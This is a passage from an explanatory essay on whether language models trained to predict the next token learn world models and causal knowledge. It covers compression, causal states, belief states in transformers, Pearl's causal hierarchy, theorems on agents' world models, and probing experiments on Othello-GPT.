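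The entropy is the unpredictability of the source itself, which no model can remove, so a better predictor saves space only by reducing the excess. The excess, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities are exactly right. The diary's entropy is about 0.81 bits per day. A model that gives "dry" and "wet" equal chances needs one bit per day, an excess of 0.19, so it uses 1,000 bits to store a thousand days. A model with the right probabilities would use about 811.

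Nobody knows $Q$ for human writing, so nobody can say exactly how much of a language model's loss is excess. Part of the entropy has little to do with facts. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of different phrasings of the same fact. A model that knew everything about a football match still couldn't be sure whether the reporter would write "won" or "beat".

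Delétang and colleagues tested compression on the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia. The common program gzip reduced the text to 32.3% of its original size. Arithmetic coding with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, reduced it to 8.3%. Chinchilla's training text included Wikipedia, so some of this advantage may come from memorized passages. The advantage disappears if the compressed size includes the model, since its weights take up about 140 times as much space as the original text.

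### From a short code to the process behind the data

The first million digits of pi look random, but a short program can print them all. A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The short program for pi captures how the digits arise, which suggests that a good enough compressor of human text would have to capture how the text arises.

The best formal support for this idea comes from a predictor that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964. It combines the predictions of every possible program, giving a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so that simpler programs count for more. If $S$ is the combined prediction and $q$ is any one of the programs, with length $\ell(q)$, then for every text $x$

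$$-\log_2 S(x) \le -\log_2 q(x) + \ell(q)$$

Suppose that $q$ is the process that produced the text and that its program is a million bits long. Solomonoff's predictor then needs at most a million more bits than $q$ to encode the text, however long the text is, so the average number of extra bits per token shrinks toward zero. No computer can carry out the full calculation, and language models are at best rough approximations to it.

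Even this ideal guarantee covers only the predictions. Someone could invent the weather diary by rolling a four-sided die and writing "wet" on a one, or by tossing two coins and writing "wet" on two heads. The probabilities are identical, so the best code is the same for both diaries, and no one could tell from the diary, however long, which method the writer used. More generally, if one hidden mechanism can produce a stream of tokens, infinitely many others can produce a stream with exactly the same statistics.

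This is one reason Yildirim and Paul speak of a leap of faith. They speculate that compression could recover the process behind the data, because a few well-chosen variables, such as the positions and weights of objects, can summarize many observations. But they warn that "there are many ways a dataset can be compressed". They also point out that several processes produce human text at once, including the rules of the language, the ways people set and answer tasks, and the events and objects people write about. A network could save many bits by capturing the grammar and the tasks while learning little about the objects.

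Compressors often do well without representing what their data describe. Gzip mostly replaces repeated strings with short references to earlier occurrences. Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained on text, compressed grayscale pieces of photographs to less than half their original size, while PNG, a format designed for images, compressed them to 58.5%. Delétang and colleagues attribute Chinchilla's result to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the preceding input. Neighboring pixels tend to have similar brightness, so Chinchilla could have saved much of the space without representing anything the photographs showed.

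A model's size also affects which regularities it captures. Pan and colleagues treat training as compressing the data into two parts, a description of the model and the data encoded using that model. A small model saves the most bits by learning syntax, which helps with every sentence. A model with more capacity can also learn widely repeated facts, and then rarer ones. They tested this on facts about individuals, some of whom appeared in the training text much more often than others. Small models learned only about the frequent individuals. Even after thorough training, models kept making up answers about individuals who appeared less often than a certain threshold, which was lower for larger models. A falling loss therefore shows that a model has learned something, but not that it has learned a particular fact or structure.

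### Histories that share a next token and histories that share a future

In computational mechanics, the more precise question is which histories a predictor must tell apart. The answer is easy to see in a small example that Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used to test neural networks in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*

A walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions. At each step it moves left, stays or moves right, and the move becomes the next token. It chooses with equal probability among the moves that keep it on the line, so "left" never occurs at position 1 and "right" never occurs at position 5. A model is given only the moves and has to predict the next one.

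There are two natural ways to group histories. One puts two histories $h$ and $h'$ together if they give the same odds for the next token:

$$P(x \mid h) = P(x \mid h') \quad \text{for every token } x$$

The other requires the same odds for the whole future:

$$P(x_1 \dots x_k \mid h) = P(x_1 \dots x_k \mid h') \quad \text{for every continuation of every length } k$$

Groups that meet the stricter condition are called causal states. The table shows how the two groupings differ for the walker.

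| Position | Left | Stay | Right | Left twice running | Right twice running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |

Positions 2, 3 and 4 are the same if we consider only the next move, so there are three groups: the left end, the middle and the right end. Vafa and colleagues call this grouping the next-token coarsening. They define it by which tokens are legal, which gives the same groups here because the walker chooses evenly among legal moves. The last two columns separate the middle positions. The walker can't go left twice from position 2 or right twice from position 4, but it can do either from position 3. The walker therefore has five causal states, one for each position.

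Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, describe causal states as the result of grouping histories by the next symbol, then by the next two, then by the next three, until no group splits further. Two symbols are enough for a line of five positions, but a line of nine would take four because its middle is further from the ends.

Next-token training scores only the prediction of the next move at each step, but each move further ahead eventually becomes the next token. Suppose a predictor stores only that the walker is somewhere in the middle. If the next move is "left", the walker may now be at position 1, where another "left" is impossible, or at position 2 or 3, where it has a probability of one third. The predictor has discarded the information needed to tell these cases apart, and the resulting error adds to the loss by an amount that depends on how often such cases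 arise.

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove this in general for sources whose statistics don't change over time. Causal states predict the future as well as the full history does. Any other grouping of histories that predicts equally well must keep different causal states separate, though it may split them into smaller groups. Among all such groupings, the causal states need the least memory.

The current causal state and the next token also determine the next causal state. For the walker, "left" leads from the third state to the second and from the second to the first, so the states and the moves between them reproduce the layout of the line. A perfect predictor that had to rely on its memory would therefore contain a world model of the walker in the structure-preserving sense.

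Shalizi and Crutchfield say that they use the word "causal" in an extremely weak sense, meaning roughly that events of one kind regularly follow events of another. *Causal blankets* (2020) adds that causal states are guaranteed to support claims about what would have happened under different conditions only if the observer can see the whole system.

### Belief states inside transformers

The walker's moves always reveal its position, but most text leaves something uncertain, such as who a pronoun refers to or what a character is planning. The best a predictor can then do is assign a probability to each possible state. These probabilities together are called a belief state.

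Consider a source that repeats a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. An observer who joins at an unknown point starts with a probability of one third for each stage of the cycle. If the first digit is 0, either the fixed 0 has just appeared, with probability 2/3, or the random digit happened to be 0, with probability 1/3. If a second 0 follows, the observer can be certain that the next digit is 1. In general, if $\eta$ is the row of current probabilities, and $T^{(x)}$ is the table of chances of producing token $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another, the new belief state is

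$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where the denominator, the total probability of seeing $x$, makes the new probabilities add up to one. This is Bayes' rule. An observer who has seen "01" and one who has seen "10" both think the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the first knows exactly where the cycle stands, and the second does not.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, asked whether transformers trained only to predict the next token keep track of belief states. Their networks had four layers and vectors of 64 numbers, and read at most ten tokens. One source of training data had three hidden states and three tokens, so each belief state consisted of three probabilities that add up to one and could be plotted as a point in a triangle. The belief states after all possible histories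 form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. When the researchers fitted a linear map from the network's final-layer vectors to the triangle, the predicted fractal appeared.

A flexible enough map could perhaps produce a fractal from any data, so the researchers ran controls. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and a map fitted to a fifth of the inputs also worked on the rest. When the researchers shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the points collapsed to the center of the triangle.

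A second data source tested whether the networks kept more than the next-token odds. It produces two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. This gives 36 belief states, many of which have the same odds for the next token. Distances between the true belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between next-token odds explained only 31%. So this network distinguished histories with the same next-token odds but different odds for later tokens, as expected from the theory.

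For the second source, however, the pattern did not appear in the final layer or any other single layer, only in the combined vectors from all the layers. This makes some sense for the final layer, which has to provide only the next-token probabilities. Combining layers also gives the linear map more inputs, which could improve the fit by itself, but the map's error fell as the network's predictions improved, which suggests that training produced the pattern.

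The experiment satisfies the information condition for representation but does not test the use condition, because the researchers did not alter the belief states to see whether the predictions changed. The sources had at most five hidden states. A complete belief state for a realistic board game or for natural language would need more numbers than a network's vectors contain, so a transformer could hold it only in compressed form.

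### Correct states without step-by-step simulation

Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, using the previous belief. A transformer instead processes the tokens of a text in parallel, through a fixed number of layers, so it can't simply apply the rule in sequence over a long text. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what small transformers do instead. Their networks had a single layer and learned from sources with three hidden states. The attention step computes approximately

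$$P(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \big[ P(s \mid t_i) - P(s) \big]$$

where $s$ is a possible current state and $t_1, \dots, t_d$ are the tokens so far. It starts from the general frequency of each state and adds one correction per token, worked out as though no other token were known. In one network the corrections shrank by 45% with each step back in the text. The result is a fractal that differs from the correct one. The rest of the layer, which processes each position separately, then turns it into something very close to the true belief states. So these networks arrived at nearly the right beliefs without following the textbook procedure.

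Whether the theorem about causal states applies directly depends on the network's design. A recurrent network, an older type, carries a fixed-size summary from token to token and loses anything the summary leaves out. A transformer can look back at every token in its context window, so even if it has merged positions 2 and 3, it can still work out the walker's position later, when the difference affects the next move. Shai and colleagues therefore apply the theorem directly to recurrent networks and treat its extension to transformers as a hypothesis that their results support.

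The walker's position is especially easy to work out by looking back at earlier moves. Every move in the text really happened, so the position is one plus the number of rights minus the number of lefts. An attention head that averages over the whole history can provide this difference in a single layer, so the network does not have to update the position after each move.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies shortcuts for simulating finite automata, which are systems with a limited number of states where the current state and the input determine the next state. Following an automaton step by step takes as many steps as there are inputs. The paper defines a shortcut as a network that computes the same states with far fewer layers than there are inputs.

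"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that every finite-state automaton has a shortcut, a way to compute its state without processing the inputs one by one. Each input acts as a table that gives a new state for every old one, and two successive tables can be combined into one. A network can therefore combine neighboring inputs in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. A hundred inputs need only about seven rounds.

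A model can track some automata without working through every move in order. Suppose the walker's line has a wall at each end, so that "left" at position 1 leaves the walker where it is. Simply counting lefts and rights now fails. After three lefts and a right, the walker is at position 2, but the count puts it two places to the left of the start. The count has to include only the moves since the walker was last at a wall. With one small change to the usual design, a transformer can do this in two layers, however long the line or the history. For other systems, such as five objects that someone keeps shuffling, no fixed number of layers is enough for histories of every length, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

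Transformers also learn shortcuts through ordinary training. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, with sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 training attempts gave the correct state more than 99% of the time on new sequences of the same kind. On the line with walls, some attention heads learned to pick out the most recent wall, much as in the proof. These networks were trained with the correct states as targets, which is more information than a language model gets. In a harder test with nine positions, the targets showed only whether the walker was at a wall, and a network still learned to predict this perfectly.

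These solutions were fragile. One task was to say whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. Transformers did very well on sequences like those in training, where about half the digits were ones, but became less accurate when the share of ones changed or the sequences grew longer. A recurrent network made no mistakes. Liu and colleagues suggest that the transformers counted the ones and then recalled whether that total was odd or even, which fails for totals that were rare or absent in training. Transformers trained to write down the intermediate states, with attention weighted toward recent tokens, also handled the new sequences.

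A network that takes a shortcut instead of simulating each step can still represent the world. If it correctly computes the walker's position from a count, that count rises and falls with the position and can serve as a representation of it, even though the network's internal process does not pass through the same intermediate states as the walker. Finding the right state inside a network therefore does not show that the network simulates the steps that led to that state.

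### What perfect prediction leaves to the learner

When several internal arrangements predict equally well, which one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to settle on certain kinds of patterns. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested one such preference in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They ran five small hidden processes side by side and gave each combination of outputs a single token, for a vocabulary of 432. The tokens didn't indicate that there were five parts. A network could track every combination of hidden states at once, which takes 242 dimensions, or keep a separate belief about each process, which takes ten. The two methods predict equally well when the processes are independent.

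The transformers represented the parts separately. About 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in their activity, and the results were similar in larger networks whose vectors had room for all 242. The researchers also replaced some of the tokens with random ones, so that separate beliefs no longer captured everything useful for prediction. The networks still moved to roughly ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and used more only later, as further training reduced the loss. For a while, then, they used a simple description in terms of parts instead of a more accurate one. If larger models have the same tendency, it would help explain how they could represent a world of many objects with vectors of limited size. But the researchers built these sources out of distinct parts, and human text may not divide so cleanly.

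An inductive bias can also make a network less likely to learn a world model. In Vafa and colleagues' tests on the walker and on Othello, networks that predicted legal moves well tended to treat different states alike when those states allowed the same next moves.

The theory's strongest guarantee is that a recurrent network with the lowest possible loss must represent two histories differently if they imply different probabilities for what follows. For a transformer, the theory guarantees only that the lowest loss requires correct next-token probabilities at every point in the text. Real models do not reach the lowest loss, and they may never learn a distinction that rarely affects the next token, because missing it barely increases the loss. The theorem about causal states also excludes histories with zero probability, so a network could predict every walk in its training text perfectly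 and still fail on a kind of walk that never occurs there.

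## Whether prediction alone can yield causal knowledge

Someone watching colored lights on a wall sees green, yellow and red repeat in that order, and soon predicts that green will follow red. The lights come from a traffic signal outside, but Goddu and colleagues point out that this person may have no idea what produces the sequence or what would change it. In the theory of causal states, the sequence has three states, one for each color, so a predictor could track them perfectly without representing the signal. Goddu and colleagues conclude that prediction can't give a language model any grasp of what makes things happen, however much text it processes.

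A mathematical result supports part of this argument. It concerns what can be determined from a given kind of data, so how strongly it counts against language models depends on what text contains.

### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels, roughly seeing, doing and imagining. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) illustrates them with medical examples. Seeing covers what a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom, doing covers whether taking an aspirin would cure a headache, and imagining covers whether the aspirin cured yesterday's headache, which depends on what would have happened without it. Pearl writes $P(y \mid x)$ for the probability of $y$ when someone observes $x$, and $P(y \mid do(x))$ for its probability when someone makes $x$ happen.

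These two probabilities can be very different. Two rooms, for example, might each have a switch and a lamp. In the first, the switch is on half the time and controls the lamp through a bad connection, so the lamp matches the switch 90% of the time. In the second, the switch isn't connected to the lamp. A hidden timer turns the switch on half the time and also controls the lamp with 90% reliability, so the lamp again matches the switch 90% of the time.

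| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on, lamp on | 45% | 45% |
| Switch on, lamp off | 5% | 5% |
| Switch off, lamp on | 5% | 5% |
| Switch off, lamp off | 45% | 45% |
| Lamp on when someone forces the switch on | 90% | 50% |

Forcing the switch on in the second room has no effect on the timer, which is still on half the time, so

$$P(\text{lamp on} \mid do(\text{switch on})) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$$

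A log of the switch and the lamp has the same statistics in both rooms, so a million more readings would not show which room it came from. The lowest possible loss is about 1.47 bits per pair of readings in either room, and a single network could reach it in both.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all systems of causes, in a precise mathematical sense of "almost all", observations leave some effects of interventions undetermined. Neither more observations nor more computation can determine them.

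Experiments leave a similar gap at the next level. Suppose tests in the first room confirm that the lamp lights 90% of the time with the switch forced on and 10% of the time with it forced off. If the switch is now on and the lamp is lit, would the lamp still be lit if the switch were off? If the bad connection simply reverses the switch's effect one time in ten, the answer is no, because this is not one of those times. Suppose instead that the lamp follows the switch 80% of the time, stays lit regardless 10% of the time, and stays dark regardless the other 10%. Experiments would give the same results, but the answer would be yes in one out of nine cases where the switch is on and the lamp is lit.

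Observation can reveal causes when combined with assumptions. *Models with a Cause* proves that sequences of tokens can determine a unique causal model if the tokens are ordered in time and standard causal assumptions hold. Such assumptions usually rule out hidden common causes like the timer. The resulting model also describes how tokens depend on earlier tokens, which may differ from how the things the tokens name depend on each other.

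### Experiments described in text

Language models learn from much more than logs of switches and lamps, because people also write about what they did, what happened next, and why. *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction* (Butkus and Kriegeskorte, 2025) gives an example from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Alice drinks from a bottle and shrinks to ten inches. She then reasons that eating a cake will get her into the garden whatever it does, because she can reach the key if she grows and creep under the door if she shrinks.

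Next-token training rewards a model for using such reports. Suppose a text describes many trials in the second room in which someone turned the switch on by hand. A model that treats these trials like ordinary observations assigns a probability of 0.9 to the lamp being lit, and its average loss on the outcome is about 1.74 bits. Assigning the correct probability of 0.5 would reduce the loss to one bit. Zhu explains that, depending on the order of the text, the same training objective can teach a model what people do in a situation, what follows from an action, or which action must have led from one situation to another.

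Pearl argued in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* that purely statistical systems, including most learning machines, could not answer causal questions. Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, asked him whether this was still true after ChatGPT. Pearl replied that the restrictions no longer hold, because "text may contain information on levels two and three". He had asked ChatGPT about a prisoner shot by two riflemen on a captain's signal. With some prompting, it explained that the prisoner would have died even if one rifleman had held his fire, because the other would still have shot.

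Pearl doubted that ChatGPT had a causal model. He thought it could cite causal information from its training text but would need prompting from scratch for a problem with the same structure in another setting, such as inoculation. Researchers can test whether a network trained on descriptions of causes can handle systems whose causal structure its training text did not spell out.

Pietsch (2026) argues in *Words as Difference Makers* that prediction alone can yield causal knowledge, because training resembles the experimental method, in which a scientist varies one circumstance at a time to see what makes a difference. A language model encounters the same words in many contexts and can learn which changes in context affect the next word. This is a plausible account of how a model finds structure in text. However, in a log from the second room, changing "switch on" to "switch off" makes a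 large difference to the next word, although the switch does not affect the lamp. Pietsch acknowledges that the structure a model finds represents the world only if its developers have chosen suitable training text. For the two rooms, that text would have to include experiments or an explanation of the wiring.

### Learning to experiment from someone else's experiments

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) distinguish passive data from observational data in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. Someone who reads a scientific paper learns passively, but the paper reports interventions, so its data are not merely observational. The researchers asked whether a network could learn to experiment by imitating records of an expert's experiments, and then use this skill on a new system.

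The simplest system had five variables, A to E, and a new set of causal links in every round. The expert first intervened on each variable in turn and saw what happened to the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. A transformer learned to predict the expert's actions, much as a language model learns to predict tokens. D never influenced E in the training records, even indirectly, but it was the strongest influence on E in the tests, where the transformer had to choose its own interventions.

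The network received close to the highest possible reward in these tests. Simple rules could have achieved some of that reward, so the researchers compared the network's choices with those of four such rules. One repeated whichever intervention had produced the highest value of the goal variable, another relied on the largest change, and two used correlations. The network's choices matched the expert strategy much more closely than they matched any of these rules. In a harder version with ten variables, only five of which mattered and were marked, the network learned to experiment on just those five, even when that combination of variables was absent from its training data.

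Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, which had been trained only on next-word prediction. Chinchilla had to find out whether color, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. It could change one feature of an object, pick the object up and see whether the reward followed. Its prompt contained four worked examples, which covered only two of the three features. Chinchilla could solve the task for the third feature only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had also picked examples that worked well for the two familiar features, so the result shows what Chinchilla could do with a good prompt but is little evidence of what it would do unprompted.

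This is good evidence against the claim that passive training can teach only correlations. Goddu and colleagues could still accept much of this evidence. The five-variable network learned its method from someone else's actions, but it discovered the causes in each new system by acting, and further tests confirmed that observing the new system was not enough. Part of their claim is also that the human concept of a cause develops from experience of goal-directed actions, both one's own and other people's. A score on a five-variable puzzle can't show whether a network has that concept.

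### Answering causal questions without acting

Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained a 12-layer transformer that had no opportunity to act. It learned to predict the next token in text they wrote in a small artificial language. The text described 59,049 systems, each with four variables and a different set of causal weights. Some strings gave noisy results of interventions, and others gave the correct answer to a counterfactual question, such as what V4 would have been if V1 had been −2. For 1,000 of the systems, the training text contained only intervention results. The researchers then asked the model counterfactual questions about those 1,000 systems.

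The network's estimates were off by 0.016 on average, on a scale from −10 to 10, compared with 2.237 for always giving the average answer. The network had never seen an answer of this kind for these systems, so it must have inferred their causal weights from the reported experiments and applied an inference method it had learned from the other systems. Probes could read the weights from its internal activity with 50% to 100% accuracy, depending on the weight, where guessing would give 33%. In one example, the researchers altered the activity so that the probe read a different weight, and the network's answers changed to the correct ones for a system with that weight.

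Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that statistical prediction may be enough for causal models to emerge. It was enough in their setting, but the conditions were favorable. The training text labeled every intervention and contained exact answers for more than 58,000 systems, all of which followed the same simple kind of equation. Restricting the equations also makes it possible to answer counterfactual questions from experiments, which isn't possible in general. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) reports a related success with systems described in the prompt, and finds that varied training data and deeper networks help.

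Ordinary text contains reports of both experiments and correlations, and the two may conflict. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, built such conflicts into artificial systems. Raising X raised Y, but a hidden factor made high values of X go with low values of Y. Small transformers, with about 25 million weights, received four records from a system and had to predict Y after an intervention on X. All their training questions were about interventions, and the transformers differed only in the kind of records they received.

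| Records in the prompt | Right direction | No clear direction | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions on X | 41 | 5 | 4 |
| Half interventions, half observations | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Observations | 7 | 14 | 29 |

The table counts systems out of 50. Even a perfect calculator would get about four or five directions wrong because of noise in the records, so the first network did about as well as possible. The failure with observations alone was to be expected, since the records gave no sign of the hidden factor. The middle row is more revealing because those prompts did contain the evidence needed. Doubling the number of interventions in the prompt did not solve the problem. But when Xun removed the observations, the same network got the direction right in seven of nine systems. It could use experiments, but often copied a correlation when one was available. Networks with 0.93 billion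 weights still got about 32% of directions wrong with mixed records, compared with 6% with interventions alone.

Full-size language models also gave mixed results in the 2023 and 2024 tests that Xun reviews. They did well on common-sense questions about causes and less well on formal ones, and they scored close to chance when inferring causes from statements about correlations. Those results predate current training methods.

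### What an agent's choices reveal

Goddu and colleagues tie causal knowledge to action. Starting from action, researchers at Google DeepMind have proved that if an agent acts well in enough situations, its choices must encode causal information.

A bet on the lamp illustrates the earlier theorem. The bet costs 70 cents and pays a dollar if the lamp is on. An agent that sees the switch on should bet in either room, since it will win 90% of the time. If it learns that someone has forced the switch on, it should still bet in the first room but decline in the second, where it would lose 20 cents on average. Anyone who watches an agent choose correctly in both situations can therefore tell which room the agent is in.

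Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, extend this idea to whole networks of causes. They vary the interventions in small steps and note where the agent's best choice changes. From these points they recover the causal links and probabilities for everything that affects the agent's payoff. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

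The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must know which intervention has occurred, and must choose well under interventions on every variable and under random mixtures of those interventions. Its decision must not affect the environment, and the best decision must depend on the environment's state. The result can fail in a negligible set of finely tuned environments. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than the best ones, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may miss weak causal links.

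*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents whose actions change the environment. The world model is a set of probabilities, one for each way an action could lead from one state to another, and the method again recovers it from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent must press a button 100 times and can commit to lighting a lamp either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. If each press lights the lamp 90% of the time, a competent agent chooses "more than $k$" when $k$ is 80 and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 95. Researchers can estimate the probability from the value of $k$ at which the agent's choice switches.

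More precisely, suppose the agent can pursue any goal made up of at most $n$ successive subgoals, and its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. If $p$ is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the recovered value $\hat{p}$ satisfies

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a true probability of 0.9 and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.14 when $n$ is 11 and 0.045 when $n$ is 101. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore encode a more accurate model.

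With $n = 1$ the formula gives no limit, and Richens and colleagues prove that no formula could. An agent that optimizes only for the immediate result can choose the better of two buttons every time. But it makes the same choices whether the buttons work 90% and 60% of the time or 50% and 10%, so nobody can work out the probabilities from those choices.

This theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent observes completely, with fixed probabilities and no state that is permanently out of reach. It also assumes that the agent is competent at every goal used in the proof. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, but the researchers still recovered a fairly accurate model when the agents performed well on average. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves versions that require only good average performance and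 allow agents to choose partly at random. In partly hidden environments, the agent must remember enough to distinguish histories that lead to clearly different results on the tests it faces, much as a good predictor must distinguish causal states. Nayebi also shows that the recovered information covers the effects of actions but generally does not settle counterfactual questions.

### What the theorems imply for language models

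In these theorems, an agent "contains" a world model if an outsider could in principle calculate the model from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues state that their result does not show that the agent uses the model for planning. A system like Blockhead that looked up the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem. So the theorems do not establish a world model in Li and colleagues' sense, which requires that the model can be read from the network's internal activity in a simple way.

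The 2024 theorem can apply to prediction, because a forecast of the lamp doesn't change the lamp. If a language model predicted correctly under every intervention on the things its text describes, its predictions would have to encode the causes of those things. But pretraining rewards only accuracy on text like the training text, and a model can do well there without being robust to changes that nobody has described. Vafa and colleagues' networks, for example, predicted planetary orbits well without learning the law of force behind them. Richens and Everitt also stress that an incentive to learn a causal model doesn't help if the training data don't determine one. The 2025 theorem applies less directly to a base model, because training gives the model no goals to pursue in an environment.

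Reinforcement learning brings a model closer to the theorem's conditions. Pearl places such training at "level one and three-fourths" of the hierarchy. He says a chess program learns which of its moves tend to win but can't infer anything about a move it hasn't tried. Some of the goals in the 2025 theorem require an agent to know what each action does in each state, so an agent limited in this way would fail at them. A language model that reliably completed a wide range of long tasks in a software sandbox would have to encode much about how the sandbox responds to its commands, though the theorem would not show which stage of training had supplied that knowledge.

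Real software has hidden parts and far more states than the 20 in the experiment, so the error formula gives no usable number for a model of that software. The conclusion also applies only to what the tasks test. An agent might have to learn what happens when it deletes a file in order to complete software tasks, but it could complete them equally well whatever it assumed about balancing a box on a ball.

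## Board games: finding the board inside the network

A written game of chess or Othello lists the moves without showing the board, but the moves determine the position exactly, so researchers can compare the true position after every move with whatever they find inside a network. Ordinary text doesn't allow this, because nobody has a complete list of the facts behind it. Toshniwal and colleagues proposed chess for this purpose in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021). Their notation gives the square a piece leaves and then the square where it lands, so an experimenter can add "e2" to the record and check whether the network completes the move legally. The legal completions depend on which piece stands on e2.

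### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, which has simpler rules than chess. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the center. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and every trapped disc changes color. A disc can change color many times, so the list of moves directly shows which squares are occupied but not which color is on each.

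In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network had eight layers and vectors of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square open to play, and nothing in the tokens indicated that C4 is next to C5. Because the moves were random, the network could lower its loss only by learning which moves were legal.

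On new games, Othello-GPT's most probable move was legal 99.99% of the time, compared with about 7% for the same network before training. To find out whether it had memorized games, Li and colleagues trained a network without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This withheld a quarter of all possible games, but the network still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time, so it can't have been recalling whole games. It could still have relied on smaller patterns, because a row of discs can look the same whatever the opening move was.

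Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, was wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% error for an untrained network. A probe with an extra layer was wrong on only 1.7%. If this stronger probe were working out the board by itself from traces of the moves, it should also do well on an untrained network, whose activity contains such traces too. It was wrong there about 25% of the time, so training had evidently made the board much easier to read.

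The last step was to change the board inside the network. Suppose the experimenters want square E6 to be black instead of white. They adjust the network's vector $x$ in small steps,

$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probe's reading, $B'$ is the board they want, $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch between the two, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. They repeated this in each layer from the middle of the network onward, since later layers also drew on unedited information and partly undid the change. If the edited board had ten legal moves, they compared those with the network's ten most probable moves and counted both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed.

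With the edits, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without them. They also tried boards that no legal game can reach, which the network could not have seen in training. The edits worked at least as well there, with 0.06 errors per position compared with 2.59. The network must have been deriving its moves, at least in part, from the altered board rather than retrieving them from a familiar game.

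### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. This makes sense because the rules for legal moves are the same for both players.

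The choice of labels matters because a linear probe can add stored numbers but can't multiply them. Let $c$ be $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, and let $p$ be $+1$ when black is to move and $-1$ when white is. Then $m = pc$ is $+1$ for the current player's discs and $-1$ for the opponent's. If the network stores $m$ and $p$, a linear probe can read $m$ easily but reads $c$ badly, because $c = pm$ is a product. Linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", but never more than 75% with "black", "white" and "empty".

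With this result, Othello-GPT meets the strict definition of a world model, which requires that the board can be read from the network by a simple method. The result also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues assigned a square to the current player by adding a fixed vector for "mine" at that square to the network's activity. This left 0.10 errors per position, about the same as the earlier method, and similar edits that erased a disc left only 0.02.

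A failed probe may therefore mean only that the experimenter chose unsuitable categories. According to *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026), when networks were trained on another task with explicit constraints linking groups of cells, their internal states were organized by those groups, rather than with one feature per cell as in Othello-GPT. Even when 64 separate probes succeed, they miss some of the board's structure. According to *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), squares and colors are distinct concepts, a structure that separate probes do not capture.

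Nanda and colleagues also traced part of the computation. Some attention heads attended only to the current player's earlier moves, and others only to the opponent's. After the first attention step, a probe could distinguish empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. This is easy because a square stays occupied once someone has played there, but computing which player owns it took more layers.

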